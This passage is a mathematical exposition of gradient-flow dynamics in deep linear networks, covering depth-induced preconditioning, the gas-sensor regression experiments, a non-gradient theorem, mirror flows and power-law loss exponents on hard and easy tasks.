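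*Geodesics in the Deep Linear Network* (2025) derives equations for the shortest paths between full-rank matrices under this metric. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Achour, Kohn and Rauhut, 2025) studies linear networks whose layers slide a small filter over the input. In most such networks, the flow from any starting point, balanced or not, is steepest descent under a metric that depends on that starting point.

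### Infinite depth

As the depth grows, the diagonal eigenvalues $N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$ grow without limit because of the factor $N$. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, divided the preconditioner by $N$, which amounts to lowering the learning rate in proportion to the depth. The sum over layers then becomes an average, and in the limit it becomes an integral:

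$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\int_0^1 (WW^\top)^{1-\tau}\,G\,(W^\top W)^{\tau}\,d\tau .$$

The eigendirections are the same as at finite depth, and the eigenvalues have the limits

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2-\sigma_{r'}^2}{2\log(\sigma_r/\sigma_{r'})}\quad\text{if }\sigma_r\ne\sigma_{r'},\qquad \sigma_r^2\quad\text{if } r=r' .$$

For singular values 8 and 1, these limits are 64, about 15.1 for each mixed direction, and 1. Divided by $N$, the eigenvalues at depth 3 are 16, 7 and 1, and at depth 10 they are about 42.2, 12.2 and 1. The limit also prevents movement in more directions than any finite depth does. If one singular value is zero and the other is $\sigma > 0$, the mixed eigenvalue divided by $N$ is $\sigma^{2-2/N}/N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. In the limit, a matrix that lacks full rank therefore cannot rotate its singular vectors into the missing directions. Cohen and colleagues avoid this case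 by working with invertible matrices.

The limiting equation describes the flow of the product as depth grows, not the flow of an infinitely deep network, because the flow of the layers has no limit. In a balanced network, each layer has singular values $\sigma_r^{1/N}$, which tend to 1 as the depth grows, so each layer approaches a rotation while the sum of squared weights grows without bound.

Cohen and colleagues tested how closely finite networks resemble the limit by simulating the end-to-end flow for $20\times20$ matrices. The loss specified only the diagonal entries, so solutions of every rank from 1 to 20 existed. They ran about 300 simulations at each depth from small random starting matrices and recorded the effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values are appreciably large. The distributions at depth 10 and at infinite depth were nearly identical, with most results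 close to rank one. The preconditioners at these two depths still differ clearly, with values of 42.2 and 64, so the similar outcomes do not mean that training followed similar paths.

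## One output: regression on gas-sensor data

Many regression problems have one number as the output for each example, such as the concentration of a gas. A linear model is then a matrix $W$ with a single row, which holds one weight per input feature. In this case, the depth-induced preconditioner is simple enough to apply by hand and takes little enough computation to run on real data. Arora and colleagues used this case for most of their experiments and for their examples of faster training.

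### The formula for a single output

A nonzero row $W$ has only one nonzero singular value, its length $\lVert W\rVert$, and the matching right singular vector points along $W$. Every direction perpendicular to $W$ has singular value zero. The general eigenvalues therefore take just two values: $N\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$ for the gradient component along $W$, and $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$ for every component perpendicular to it. With balanced layers and no weight decay, the flow is

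$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\lVert W\rVert^{2-\frac2N}\Bigl(G+(N-1)\,\frac{G\cdot W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\,W\Bigr).$$

Depth scales the whole gradient by a power of the length of $W$ and multiplies the component along $W$ by a further factor of $N$. The preconditioner's two eigenvalues therefore differ by a factor of $N$, whatever the weights are. With several outputs, the spread of the singular values also affects how much the eigenvalues differ.

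Take $W=(3,4)$ and $G=(1,0)$. The length of $W$ is 5, and the part of $G$ that lies along $W$ is $(0.36,\,0.48)$. At depth 2 the transformed gradient is

$$5\,\bigl[(1,0)+(0.36,\,0.48)\bigr]=(6.8,\;2.4).$$

The second weight falls even though the loss does not depend on it to first order, because the extra push along $W$ changes both weights. At depth 3 the transformed gradient is about $(14.7,\,8.2)$, which is 29° from the original gradient, compared with 19° at depth 2. As the depth grows, this angle approaches 53°, the angle between $G$ and $W$.

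The formula also separates into an equation for the length of $W$ and an equation for its direction. Write $\hat W=W/\lVert W\rVert$ for the unit vector along $W$, $G_\parallel$ for the number $G\cdot\hat W$, and $G_\perp$ for the part of $G$ perpendicular to $W$. Then

$$\frac{d\lVert W\rVert}{dt}=-N\lVert W\rVert^{2-\frac2N}\,G_\parallel,\qquad \frac{d\hat W}{dt}=-\lVert W\rVert^{1-\frac2N}\,G_\perp .$$

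For a plain weight vector, the rate of turning is proportional to $1/\lVert W\rVert$, so a short vector turns quickly. At depth 2, the rate does not depend on the vector's length. At depth 3 and above, a short vector both turns and grows slowly.

### Adaptive steps and momentum

For training that starts near zero, Arora and colleagues interpret the factor $N$ as the kind of momentum already described, and $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$ as an adaptive learning rate that increases the step size as the weights move away from their initial values.

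Both comparisons have limits. Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad give each weight its own learning rate, based on that weight's past gradients. The factor $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$ is the same for all the weights and depends only on their current values. If the weights move back towards the origin, the steps shrink again, whatever the past gradients were.

Ordinary momentum keeps the weights moving after the gradient has vanished, so they can coast across a flat region or overshoot a minimum. Under the depth-induced flow, the weights stop wherever $G=0$. The extra term can also reverse direction. For a vector times a scalar, Arora and colleagues write it as $-\gamma W$, where $\gamma$ has the same sign as $G\cdot W$. While the loss falls as $W$ grows, $\gamma$ is negative and the term lengthens $W$. Once $W$ is too long, $\gamma$ is positive and the term shrinks $W$, much as weight decay does.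 The factor $N$ therefore speeds up the shrinking as much as it sped up the growth.

### The gas-sensor experiments

The theory assumes tiny steps and balanced layers, conditions that real training doesn't meet exactly. To test whether the formula still holds, Arora and colleagues used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013). Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015), in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*, describe how they collected it. Over 36 months they exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases. In each measurement, clean air flowed through the chamber for 50 seconds, then the gas for 100 seconds, then clean air for another 200. They summarised each sensor's response in eight numbers, two for the size of the change in resistance and six for how fast it rose and decayed, so each measurement has 128 features.

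Arora and colleagues used the "Ethanol" task, which they describe as 2,565 examples with gas concentration as the target. Fonollosa and colleagues published counts that add up to 1,641 measurements for ethanol and 2,565 for acetone, so either the experiment used acetone or a label in the dataset is wrong. The comparison between depths does not depend on the gas, because every model trained on the same examples.

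The networks had no bias terms, and their initial weights came from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The loss was either the squared error or the fourth power of the error.

**Accuracy of the formula.** Arora and colleagues trained depth-2 and depth-3 networks by ordinary gradient descent on the layers, with a learning rate of 0.001. They also trained a single weight vector with the single-output formula for $N=2$ and $N=3$. For both losses, each network's loss curve nearly matched that of its single-vector counterpart. The small random layers were only approximately balanced, but that was enough for the formula to be accurate here.

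Hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar curves, as the end-to-end equation predicts. With one output, balance forces every layer to have rank one, so extra width goes unused. Arora and colleagues therefore used width 1 in the remaining linear experiments, where each extra layer adds only one weight.

The deeper networks converged faster in these runs, but Arora and colleagues do not count this as evidence that depth helps. All the models shared one learning rate, and depth changes the effective step size, so a shallow model might have needed a larger rate. For a fair comparison, they tried ten learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.5 for each model and kept the one that gave the fastest convergence.

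With tuned learning rates, the deeper networks trained slightly slower than a single vector under squared error, but much faster under the fourth-power loss. The slowdown agrees with an earlier analysis by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, which found that depth slows training modestly. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differ by a factor of 2 or 5, so the search could easily miss the best rate by enough to explain the small difference under squared error. The large difference under the fourth-power loss is harder to explain that way.

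Arora and colleagues also compared depth with methods designed to speed up training. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the root of the sum of its past squared gradients, AdaDelta uses running averages instead, and Adam combines a running average with momentum. Under the fourth-power loss, a depth-3 network trained by plain gradient descent learned faster than a single vector trained by AdaGrad or AdaDelta, with the learning rate tuned for each. AdaGrad was even slower than plain gradient descent on a single vector, probably because its sum keeps the huge gradients from the start, so its steps stay short after the loss has flattened.

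Adam on a single vector was considerably faster than gradient descent on the depth-3 network. Adam also became faster when the model had two or three layers, but this finding is weaker than the others because Arora and colleagues ran Adam at its default learning rate for every depth. Depth may therefore have helped partly by changing the effective step size, the problem that led them to tune the rates for gradient descent. The theory does not cover Adam either. Arora and colleagues also reported a speed-up in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits.

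### Stalling and identity initialisation

Adding more layers soon stopped helping. Under the fourth-power loss, a depth-4 network made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations. A depth-8 network had still made none after 100,000, and it either stalled or diverged at every learning rate in the search.

The starting weights explain the stall. With 128 features and hidden layers of width 1, the first layer has a norm of about 0.11, and every later layer is a single number, typically about 0.01 in size. At the start, the factor that multiplies the gradient along $W$ is about $0.013$ at depth 2, $3\times10^{-6}$ at depth 3, $4\times10^{-10}$ at depth 4 and $9\times10^{-26}$ at depth 8. No learning rate up to 0.5 makes up for the factor at depth 8. How long the stall lasts depends on both depth and initialisation scale, by a formula that matters again for matrix completion.

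Larger starting weights avoid the problem, as long as the product does not become too large. Arora and colleagues added 1 to each diagonal entry of every layer, which makes each layer close to an identity matrix. The depth-4 and depth-8 networks then both made progress immediately and trained faster than a single vector.

For one output and hidden layers of width 1, this *identity initialisation* starts the first layer near $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and every later layer near 1, so $W$ also starts near $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The layers are nearly balanced, so the single-output formula applies. Since $W$ has length about 1 at any depth, the factor is about $N$ along $W$ and about 1 in every other direction.

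The momentum interpretation does not apply here because it requires a start near zero. Initially, the factor of $N$ favours the first feature in the dataset only because it is listed first. The gas-sensor results show that this arbitrary preference can do less harm than a long stall, but they do not show that it helps.

### Two coordinates and a fourth-power loss

The fourth-power loss is very steep far from the minimum and very flat near it. To see how depth can exploit this shape, Arora and colleagues analysed a problem with only two examples. The input $(1,0)$ has the label $y_1$ and the input $(0,1)$ has the label $y_2$, so each weight has its own target:

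$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac14(w_1-y_1)^4+\tfrac14(w_2-y_2)^4 .$$

Let $\Delta_i=w_i-y_i$ be the remaining errors. One step of plain gradient descent multiplies $\Delta_i$ by $1-\eta\Delta_i^2$. If both weights start near zero, the errors start near $-y_1$ and $-y_2$, and training diverges unless $\eta$ is below both $2/y_1^2$ and $2/y_2^2$.

Let $y_1=1000$ and $y_2=1$. The first target caps the learning rate at $2\times10^{-6}$, although $w_2$ alone could reach its target in a single step with $\eta=1$. At the capped rate, $w_2$ needs about 25 million steps to reduce its error from 1 to 0.1. According to Arora and colleagues, most common methods have the same difficulty because the two coordinates do not influence each other.

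In the single-output formula, the coordinates affect each other through $\lVert W\rVert$. As $w_1$ approaches 1000, so does $\lVert W\rVert$, and at depth 2 the gradient for $w_2$ is multiplied by about 1000. The gradient for $w_1$ is multiplied by the same factor, but the error in $w_1$ is by then so small that its cube remains small even after multiplication.

For the speed-up in this example, Arora and colleagues derived a lower bound of $y_1/(4\varepsilon_1)$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the starting sizes of $w_1$ and $w_2$. The derivation makes these assumptions:

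- The loss is the fourth power, the depth is 2 and there is no weight decay.
- The target $y_1$ is much larger than $y_2$, which is of order 1.
- The starting weights are much smaller than $y_2$, and their ratio $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2$ is close to $y_1/y_2$.
- The product $\varepsilon_1y_1$ is much larger than 1.
- Each step follows the end-to-end formula with a finite learning rate. It is not a step of gradient descent on the two layers.

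With $y_1=1000$, choosing $\varepsilon_1=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.0001$ makes the derivation's learning rate $1/(2\varepsilon_1y_1^2)=5\times10^{-6}$. At the start, $\lVert W\rVert$ is about 0.1 and the gradient for $w_1$ is about $-10^9$. The factor of 2 along $W$ doubles the step, so $w_1$ moves by about $5\times10^{-6}\cdot2\cdot0.1\cdot10^9=1000$ and lands almost exactly on its target. The same step takes $w_2$ to about 0.5. From then on, $w_2$ moves as it would under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/(2\varepsilon_1y_1)=0.005$, which is 2,500 times the cap of $2\times10^{-6}$ and matches the bound. The error in $w_2$ now falls to 0.1 in about 10,000 steps.

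The last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose we train the layers themselves, with $w_1=ab$ and both factors starting at $\sqrt{0.1}$. The first step at the same learning rate multiplies each factor by about 5,000 and sends $w_1$ to about 2.5 million. The end-to-end formula omits the $\eta^2$ term, which here is 2,500 times the term it keeps. This ratio equals $y_1/(4\varepsilon_1)$, so the approximation is worse when the predicted speed-up is larger. A learning rate of about $10^{-7}$ brings the actual product close to 1000 in one step, and the resulting speed-up for $w_2$ is about 50.

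The learning rate also has to be very precise. Even under the end-to-end formula, a rate 2% too high or too low makes $w_1$ miss its target by about 20, and the large multiplier then makes it diverge. A safer rate, one that shrinks the error in $w_1$ from every point between 0 and $y_1$, must satisfy $\eta<27/(4y_1^3)$, which limits the speed-up to at most $27/8$, about 3.4, for any $y_1$ and $\varepsilon_1$. The search on the gas-sensor task tried only ten widely spaced learning rates and was very unlikely to find such a precise value, so its speed-up probably came from a milder form of the mechanism, without the single jump to the target.

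Cohen and Razin state a more general result for losses with any even power from 4 upwards. For any factor, however large, there is a regression problem on which the end-to-end formula beats plain gradient descent by more than that factor when each uses its best learning rate. They attribute this to a steep slope followed by a flat valley, where plain gradient descent must keep using the short steps it needed on the slope. This result is also for the end-to-end formula with finite steps.

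Squared error lacks this advantage. As Watanabe and colleagues point out, the mechanism works only if the effective step for $w_1$ shrinks with its error, so that the larger multiplier does not destabilise it. Under squared error, the curvature is constant. At depth 2, the multiplier for $w_1$ near its target is $2y_1$, which caps the learning rate at $1/y_1$. The effective rate for $w_2$ is then at most 1. A plain weight vector could use any rate up to 2 for both coordinates, and a rate of 1 would solve the problem in one step. Depth can still speed up training on squared error through a different mechanism, which depends on how the target is spread over the directions in the data.

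### Why no penalty has the same effect

Arora and colleagues proved that, with one output and a depth above 2, the transformed gradient is not the gradient of any function, so no penalty added to the loss can reproduce the effect of depth. Here $F(W)$ denotes this transformed gradient, which is the right side of the single-output flow without its minus sign, with $F(0)=0$. The theorem assumes that the original gradient $G$ is continuous near $W=0$ and nonzero at $W=0$.

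The integral of a gradient along a path equals the total change in the function, so it is zero along any closed path. To prove that $F$ is not the gradient of any function, we only need to find one closed path along which the integral of $F$ is not zero.

Let $e$ be the unit vector in the direction of $G(0)$, and choose radii $r<R$. The path runs straight from $-Re$ to $-re$, follows a half circle of radius $r$ to $re$, continues straight to $Re$, and returns to $-Re$ along a half circle of radius $R$. Suppose at first that the gradient is constant and equal to $e$.

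- On the straight parts, $W$ lies along $e$, so the gradient gets the full factor of $N$ and $F=N\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}e$. Each part contributes $\frac{N}{3-2/N}\bigl(R^{3-2/N}-r^{3-2/N}\bigr)$.
- On the half circles, the path is perpendicular to $W$, so the extra push along $W$ contributes nothing. Only $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}e$ counts. The inner half circle contributes $2r^{3-2/N}$, and the outer one, which runs against $e$, contributes $-2R^{3-2/N}$.

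The total is

$$\Bigl(\frac{2N}{3-2/N}-2\Bigr)\Bigl(R^{3-\frac2N}-r^{3-\frac2N}\Bigr).$$

At $N=3$, the constant in front is $\frac{6}{7/3}-2=\frac{18}{7}-2=\frac47$. At $N=2$ it is $\frac42-2=0$. It is zero only if $N=3-2/N$, that is, if $(N-1)(N-2)=0$. At depth 1 there is no transformation, and at depth 2 the amplification along the straight parts exactly cancels the contribution from the half circle. For any larger depth the total is positive.

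A real gradient varies, but continuity makes it nearly constant close to the origin. Arora and colleagues split $G$ into its value at zero and a remainder, and bound the remainder's contribution to the integral. Both contributions scale with the same power of $R$, but the remainder also goes to zero with $R$, so the constant part dominates when $R$ is small. At $N=3$, with $r$ chosen to halve the last bracket, it is enough for $G$ to differ from $G(0)$ by less than about 1.5% of its length everywhere on the path. A path through the origin would give a shorter proof, but they go around it to show that the result does not come from the special definition of $F$ at that point.

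Depth 2 is an exception for some losses. Arora and colleagues give the example of a linear loss $L=W\cdot U$ with a fixed vector $U$, for which $F$ is the gradient of $\lVert W\rVert\,(W\cdot U)$. For the squared loss $\tfrac12\lVert W-Y\rVert^2$, which arises when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $F$ is the gradient of $\tfrac23\lVert W\rVert^3-\lVert W\rVert\,(W\cdot Y)$. With unequal variances, $F$ is again not the gradient of any function.

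By the theorem, plain gradient descent on a single vector cannot follow the same path as the deep network, even if we add a fixed penalty to the loss or use any other fixed loss. We can still apply the formula for $F$ directly to a single vector, as Arora and colleagues did in their first experiment. The theorem also doesn't rule out steepest descent under a different measure of length. In the metric from the previous section, the flow is steepest descent on the original loss. Menon notes that the layers converge to a critical point at exactly the same rate as their product.

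### A mirror flow with a changing clock

An explicit function can also determine where training ends, even though no function has $F$ as its gradient. A *mirror flow* moves $\nabla\Phi(W)$, instead of $W$, in the direction $-G$, where $\Phi$ is a strictly convex function. This is equivalent to preconditioning $G$ with the inverse Hessian of $\Phi$. If many solutions fit the data exactly, a mirror flow that starts at the minimum of $\Phi$ converges to the one with the smallest $\Phi$.

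The depth-2 preconditioner for one output is not the inverse of any such matrix. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, found a way round this obstacle. Multiplying the right side of a differential equation by a positive number changes how fast the solution travels but not its path, so we may look for a mirror flow that runs on a different clock. For balanced layers at depth 2, they obtained

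$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla\Phi(W)=-\lVert W\rVert^{1/2}\,G,\qquad \Phi(W)=\tfrac23\lVert W\rVert^{3/2}.$$

Azulay and colleagues worked with squared loss and assumed that training reaches an exact fit. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (Vega, Molinari and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for convex losses that attain a minimum and have a sufficiently regular gradient. The initial weights must be balanced and have a lower loss than $W=0$, which keeps the path away from the origin, where $\Phi$ has no second derivative. The gap between the loss and its minimum then shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$. Vega and colleagues present their result as a counterpart to the impossibility theorem of Arora and colleagues, because it gives an explicit description after a suitable change of geometry and time scale.

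They also give a general equation for mirror functions that depend only on the length of $W$. Matching it to the single-output formula extends the description to every depth, with

$$\Phi(W)=\frac{N}{N+1}\lVert W\rVert^{1+\frac1N}\quad\text{and a clock factor of}\quad \lVert W\rVert^{1-\frac1N}.$$

From this description we can work out which solution training reaches when there are more weights than examples. The loss gradient is always a linear combination of the training inputs, so the component of $\nabla\Phi(W)$ in any direction orthogonal to all of them keeps its starting value. Since $\nabla\Phi(W)=W/\lVert W\rVert^{1-1/N}$, the components of $W$ in those directions must grow in proportion to $\lVert W\rVert^{1-1/N}$ as $W$ grows.

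A single training example with input $(1,0)$ and label 1 determines $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ free. Starting from $(0.01,\,0.01)$, plain gradient flow ends at $(1,\,0.01)$, because the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is always zero. From the same start, the flow ends at about $(1,\,0.084)$ at depth 2 and $(1,\,0.17)$ at depth 3. The extra push along $W$ increases $w_2$ along with $w_1$, just as it moved the second weight in the example with $W=(3,4)$.

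Azulay and colleagues proved that as the starting weights of a depth-2 network shrink to zero, its solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest length, here $(1,0)$. Gradient flow without factorisation has the same limit but approaches it faster. If the starting vector is 100 times smaller, the final $w_2$ is 100 times smaller without factorisation, about 10 times smaller at depth 2 and only about 4.6 times smaller at depth 3.

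## Squared loss with a power-law spectrum: when depth speeds learning

Arora and colleagues found that depth brought no gain under squared error on the gas-sensor data once they had tuned the learning rates, but this was a single dataset. Watanabe and colleagues analysed a family of regression tasks and proved that, under gradient flow, extra layers make the loss fall as a steeper power of time on hard tasks but leave the power unchanged on easy ones.

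### Hard and easy tasks

Each input in this family has $d$ uncorrelated features with mean zero. In real data, these would be the principal directions of the inputs, sorted by variance. Feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i=i^{-a}$ and its correct weight is $\beta_i=i^{-b}$, leaving out constant factors. The labels contain no noise, so the loss over all possible inputs is

$$L(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i\,(\beta_i-w_i)^2 .$$

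If the weights start near zero, feature $i$ contributes about $\tfrac12\lambda_i\beta_i^2$ to the initial loss. All the features beyond number $k$ together contribute an amount proportional to $k^{-(a+2b-1)}$. Since $\lambda_k=k^{-a}$, this amount is proportional to $\lambda_k^{\,p}$, where

$$p=\frac{a+2b-1}{a}$$

is the *task exponent*. It measures how quickly the remaining loss falls as training works through the features from high variance to low. Watanabe and colleagues assume that $p$ is positive, which keeps the initial loss finite however many features there are.

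A task is hard if $p<1$, or equivalently if $b<\tfrac12$. The target weights then fall so slowly, if at all, that the length of the target vector grows without limit as $d$ increases. Much of the target lies along features that barely vary, and those features produce small gradients even when their weights are far from correct. In an easy task, with $p>1$, the target vector has bounded length. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan write in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) that hard tasks are more representative of real datasets.

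For example, $a=2$ and $b=0$ give $p=0.5$. The variances are $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\dots$ and every target weight is 1. Gradient flow on a single weight vector shrinks the error in $w_i$ as $e^{-t/i^2}$, so the tenth feature takes about 100 units of time to fit and the hundredth about 10,000. At time $t$ the flow has fitted roughly the first $\sqrt t$ features. The rest contribute about $1/(2\sqrt t)$ to the loss, which therefore falls as $t^{-0.5}$. For any $p$, the loss of a single vector falls as $t^{-p}$.

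### Cancelling the projection

With several layers, the features no longer train independently. Close to balance, the single-output preconditioner is

$$\lVert W\rVert^{2-\frac2N}\bigl(I+(N-1)P_W\bigr),$$

where $P_W$ projects onto the direction of $W$. For random layers, Watanabe and colleagues proved that the relative error of this expression is at most a constant times the conserved imbalance divided by $\lVert W\rVert^{2/N}$, so it shrinks as $W$ grows.

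The projection is awkward because it makes the movement of each weight depend on all the others. To remove it, Watanabe and colleagues follow the rescaled vector

$$z=\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^{1-1/N}},$$

whose length is $\lVert W\rVert^{1/N}$, the size of one balanced layer. If $W$ grows by 1%, $z$ grows by only $1/N$ of 1%, whereas a turn of $W$ turns $z$ by the same angle. The rescaling therefore shrinks movement along $W$ by a factor of $N$ compared with movement across it, and this exactly cancels the preconditioner's extra factor of $N$. The vector $z$ is also the gradient $\nabla\Phi(W)$ from the mirror flow for one output.

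The remaining power of $\lVert W\rVert$ disappears from the relaxation rates if time runs on a different clock, defined by

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt}=\lVert W\rVert^{2-\frac2N}.$$

At depth 1, $\tau$ is ordinary time. For balanced layers, each coordinate of $z$ then satisfies

$$\frac{dz_i}{d\tau}=-\lambda_iz_i+\frac{\lambda_i\beta_i}{\lVert W\rVert^{1-1/N}} .$$

At any depth, each coordinate relaxes at its own rate $\lambda_i$. Depth enters only through the last denominator, which all the features share and which changes too slowly to alter the order in which the network fits them. At clock time $\tau$, features with variance well above $1/\tau$ have nearly reached their target weights, while those with variance well below $1/\tau$ are still close to zero and account for most of the loss. By the definition of $p$, their contribution is proportional to $\tau^{-p}$, so the loss follows the same law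 in $\tau$ at every depth.

### How fast the clock runs

Ordinary training time depends on how quickly $\lVert W\rVert$ grows. In the example with $p=0.5$, the network has fitted about $\sqrt\tau$ features at clock reading $\tau$, each with weight 1, so $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt\tau$. Watanabe and colleagues proved more generally that $\lVert W\rVert^2$ grows as $\tau^{1-p}$ on hard tasks, grows as $\log\tau$ at $p=1$, and stays bounded on easy tasks.

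On a hard task, then, each newly fitted feature lengthens $W$ and speeds up the clock for the features that are still unfitted. More layers raise the length to a higher power. At depth 2 in the example, $d\tau/dt$ is proportional to $\lVert W\rVert$ and hence to $\tau^{1/4}$. Solving this equation gives $\tau\propto t^{4/3}$, and the loss $\tau^{-1/2}$ becomes $t^{-2/3}$. The same calculation for any depth gives

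$$L\;\propto\;\begin{cases}t^{-pN/[1+p(N-1)]}&\text{if }p<1,\\[2pt] t^{-1}(\log t)^{-(N-1)/N}&\text{if }p=1,\\[2pt] t^{-p}&\text{if }p>1.\end{cases}$$

These are the resulting powers of $1/t$:

| Task exponent $p$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | $N=4$ | Limit of large $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 |
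| 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

At $p=0.5$, reducing the loss by a factor of ten multiplies the training time by 100 with a single vector, by about 32 at depth 2, by about 22 at depth 3, and by 10 in the limit of infinite depth. In that limit the loss exponent is 1 for every hard task, so depth can bring a hard task close to the boundary between hard and easy but never past it.

On an easy task, $\lVert W\rVert$ levels off near the norm of the target. Depth then changes the speed of training only by a constant factor, which a different learning rate could reproduce, so the exponent stays at $p$.

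These laws hold over a limited period. For small random weights, Watanabe and colleagues measure $t$ from when the network leaves the neighbourhood of zero, which takes longer in deeper networks. On hard tasks, the initialisation scale only has to be below a fixed constant, but on easy tasks it must shrink as the number of features grows. The hard-task law also holds for standard random weights, where the layers start at a scale of about 1, because the growth of $W$ eventually outweighs its initial value. The power law stops when $\tau$ reaches the order of $d^a$ and the network begins to fit its last feature. The loss then falls exponentially in $\tau$.

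### Flow time and numbers of steps

Flow time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so the exponents compare networks trained with the same small learning rate. A stability argument suggests that the advantage of depth disappears if each depth uses its own best rate.

One step of gradient descent advances the clock by $\eta\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$. The preconditioner also multiplies the curvature along the first feature, $\lambda_1$, by at least $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$. Once the network has fitted that feature, the steps remain stable only if

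$$\eta\,\lVert W\rVert^{2-\frac2N}<\frac{2}{\lambda_1}.$$

The left side is the clock's advance, so no stable step can move the clock by more than $2/\lambda_1$ at any depth. Gradient descent on a single vector moves it by nearly that much at every step, from the first, if the learning rate is just under $2/\lambda_1$. The loss after $T$ steps is then of order $T^{-p}$, and a deeper network can improve on this by at most a constant factor. In the example with $p=0.5$ and 2,048 features, the target has length 45. The learning rate can be as high as 2 for a single vector, but it must eventually fall below about 0.044 at depth 2 and 0.012 at depth 3.

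This reconciles the new exponents with the result of Arora and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. In *Optimal learning rate scaling depends on data in deep scalar linear networks*, Zhang, Latham and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, for products of single numbers, the best learning rate at each depth depends on the data, and that training speed depends only weakly on depth when this rate is used. The best rate depends on the data because the scalar multiplier depends on the target. At depth 3, the multiplier is 16 times as large near a target of 8 as near a target of 1, so a rule that adjusts the learning rate for depth alone will be wrong for one of them.

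The faster power law could still help when something other than this curvature limits the learning rate, such as gradient noise or other parts of a larger model.

### Synthetic tasks and the number of features

Watanabe and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic tasks with 2,048 features and $a=2$. They trained networks of depth 1 to 4 from small random weights with a learning rate of 0.01. The loss curves became steeper with depth at $p=0.6$, less so at $p=1$, and not at all at $p=1.4$. When plotted against $\tau$, the curves followed the same power law at every depth. The researchers also estimated exponents at six values of $p$ from 0.4 to 1.4, using five random starts for each, and the standard deviation between starts never exceeded about 0.004.

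The gain is harder to see with standard random weights. Watanabe and colleagues trained on a task with $p=0.4$ and varied the number of features from 128 to 8,192. The measured exponents approached the predicted values as the number of features increased, but more slowly in deeper networks.

The reason is that the theory holds only if the layers outgrow their starting size. A finite task limits this growth, because $\lVert W\rVert$ cannot grow much beyond order $d^{(1-2b)/2}$, and each layer reaches only the $N$th root of that. In this experiment $b=-0.175$, so, leaving out constant factors, a single vector grows to a length of about 26 with 128 features and about 440 with 8,192. At depth 4, the corresponding layer sizes are about 2.3 and 4.6, not far above the initial scale of 1. Tasks with $p$ just below 1 have the same problem at every depth, since even the full target is short. With $p=0.9$,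 $a=2$ and 8,192 features, the length of $W$ is about 2.5 by the same estimate.

### Image data and ReLU networks

To test data with real-world structure, Watanabe and colleagues used CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million $32\times32$ colour images. The network had to predict from the 3,072 pixel values whether an image showed an aeroplane. They measured the loss relative to that of the best linear predictor, so the experiment tests how fast a linear model approaches its own optimum, not how well it recognises aeroplanes.

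The variances and target weights of real data follow a power law only approximately. Watanabe and colleagues summed $\lambda_i\beta_i^2$ over all directions beyond the $k$th and fitted the sums to a power of $\lambda_k$, which gave an effective $p$ of about 0.478. The task is therefore hard, with predicted exponents of 0.48, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.79 for depths 1 to 4. The loss did fall more steeply in deeper networks. The four curves nearly coincided when plotted against $\tau$, and $\lVert W\rVert^2$ grew approximately as predicted. Each curve came from a single run with standard random weights.

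All four networks trained with a learning rate of 0.002 until the clock reached one million. Because the inputs were scaled to a largest variance of 1, the single vector could have used a rate of almost 2, which would have cut its training from 500 million steps to about 500,000. The experiment therefore confirms the theory of the flow but does not show that a deep linear network solves this problem fastest.

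The last test used *ReLU* networks, which are nonlinear because they set negative values to zero between layers. Watanabe and colleagues trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 on the synthetic tasks for 100,000 steps, with a fresh batch of 4,096 examples at each step. At $p=0.6$, deeper networks had a lower loss late in training. At $p=1.4$, the curves converged and crossed, with no consistent advantage for depth. The difference between the two tasks was smaller than in linear networks, and it is harder to interpret because ReLU networks of different depths can represent different functions. Each curve again came from a single run, and all runs used a learning rate of 0.01.

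### The disagreement over depth 3 and beyond

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, had studied the same kind of power-law task and reached a different conclusion. In the notation used here, they found that the loss on hard tasks falls as $t^{-2p/(1+p)}$ at every depth from 2 upwards. They suggested that the task's structure might produce some universal behaviour across linear network architectures. Their result agrees with that of Watanabe and colleagues at depth 2. At depth 3 with $p=0.5$, Bordelon and Pehlevan predict an exponent of 0.67 and Watanabe and colleagues predict 0.75.

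Both derivations use a multiplier $K(t)$ that speeds up the fitting of all features together, as $\lVert W\rVert^{2-2/N}$ does in the balanced theory. If the accumulated clock $\int K\,dt$ grows as $t^\chi$, then $K$ grows as $t^{\chi-1}$ and the loss falls as $t^{-p\chi}$. A second relation between $K$ and the loss is needed to find $\chi$. Bordelon and Pehlevan took

$$K\propto t^{\,1-p\chi}$$

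from the earlier work with Atanasov on two-layer networks. Equating the two powers of $t$ gives $\chi=2/(1+p)$ and hence their exponent.

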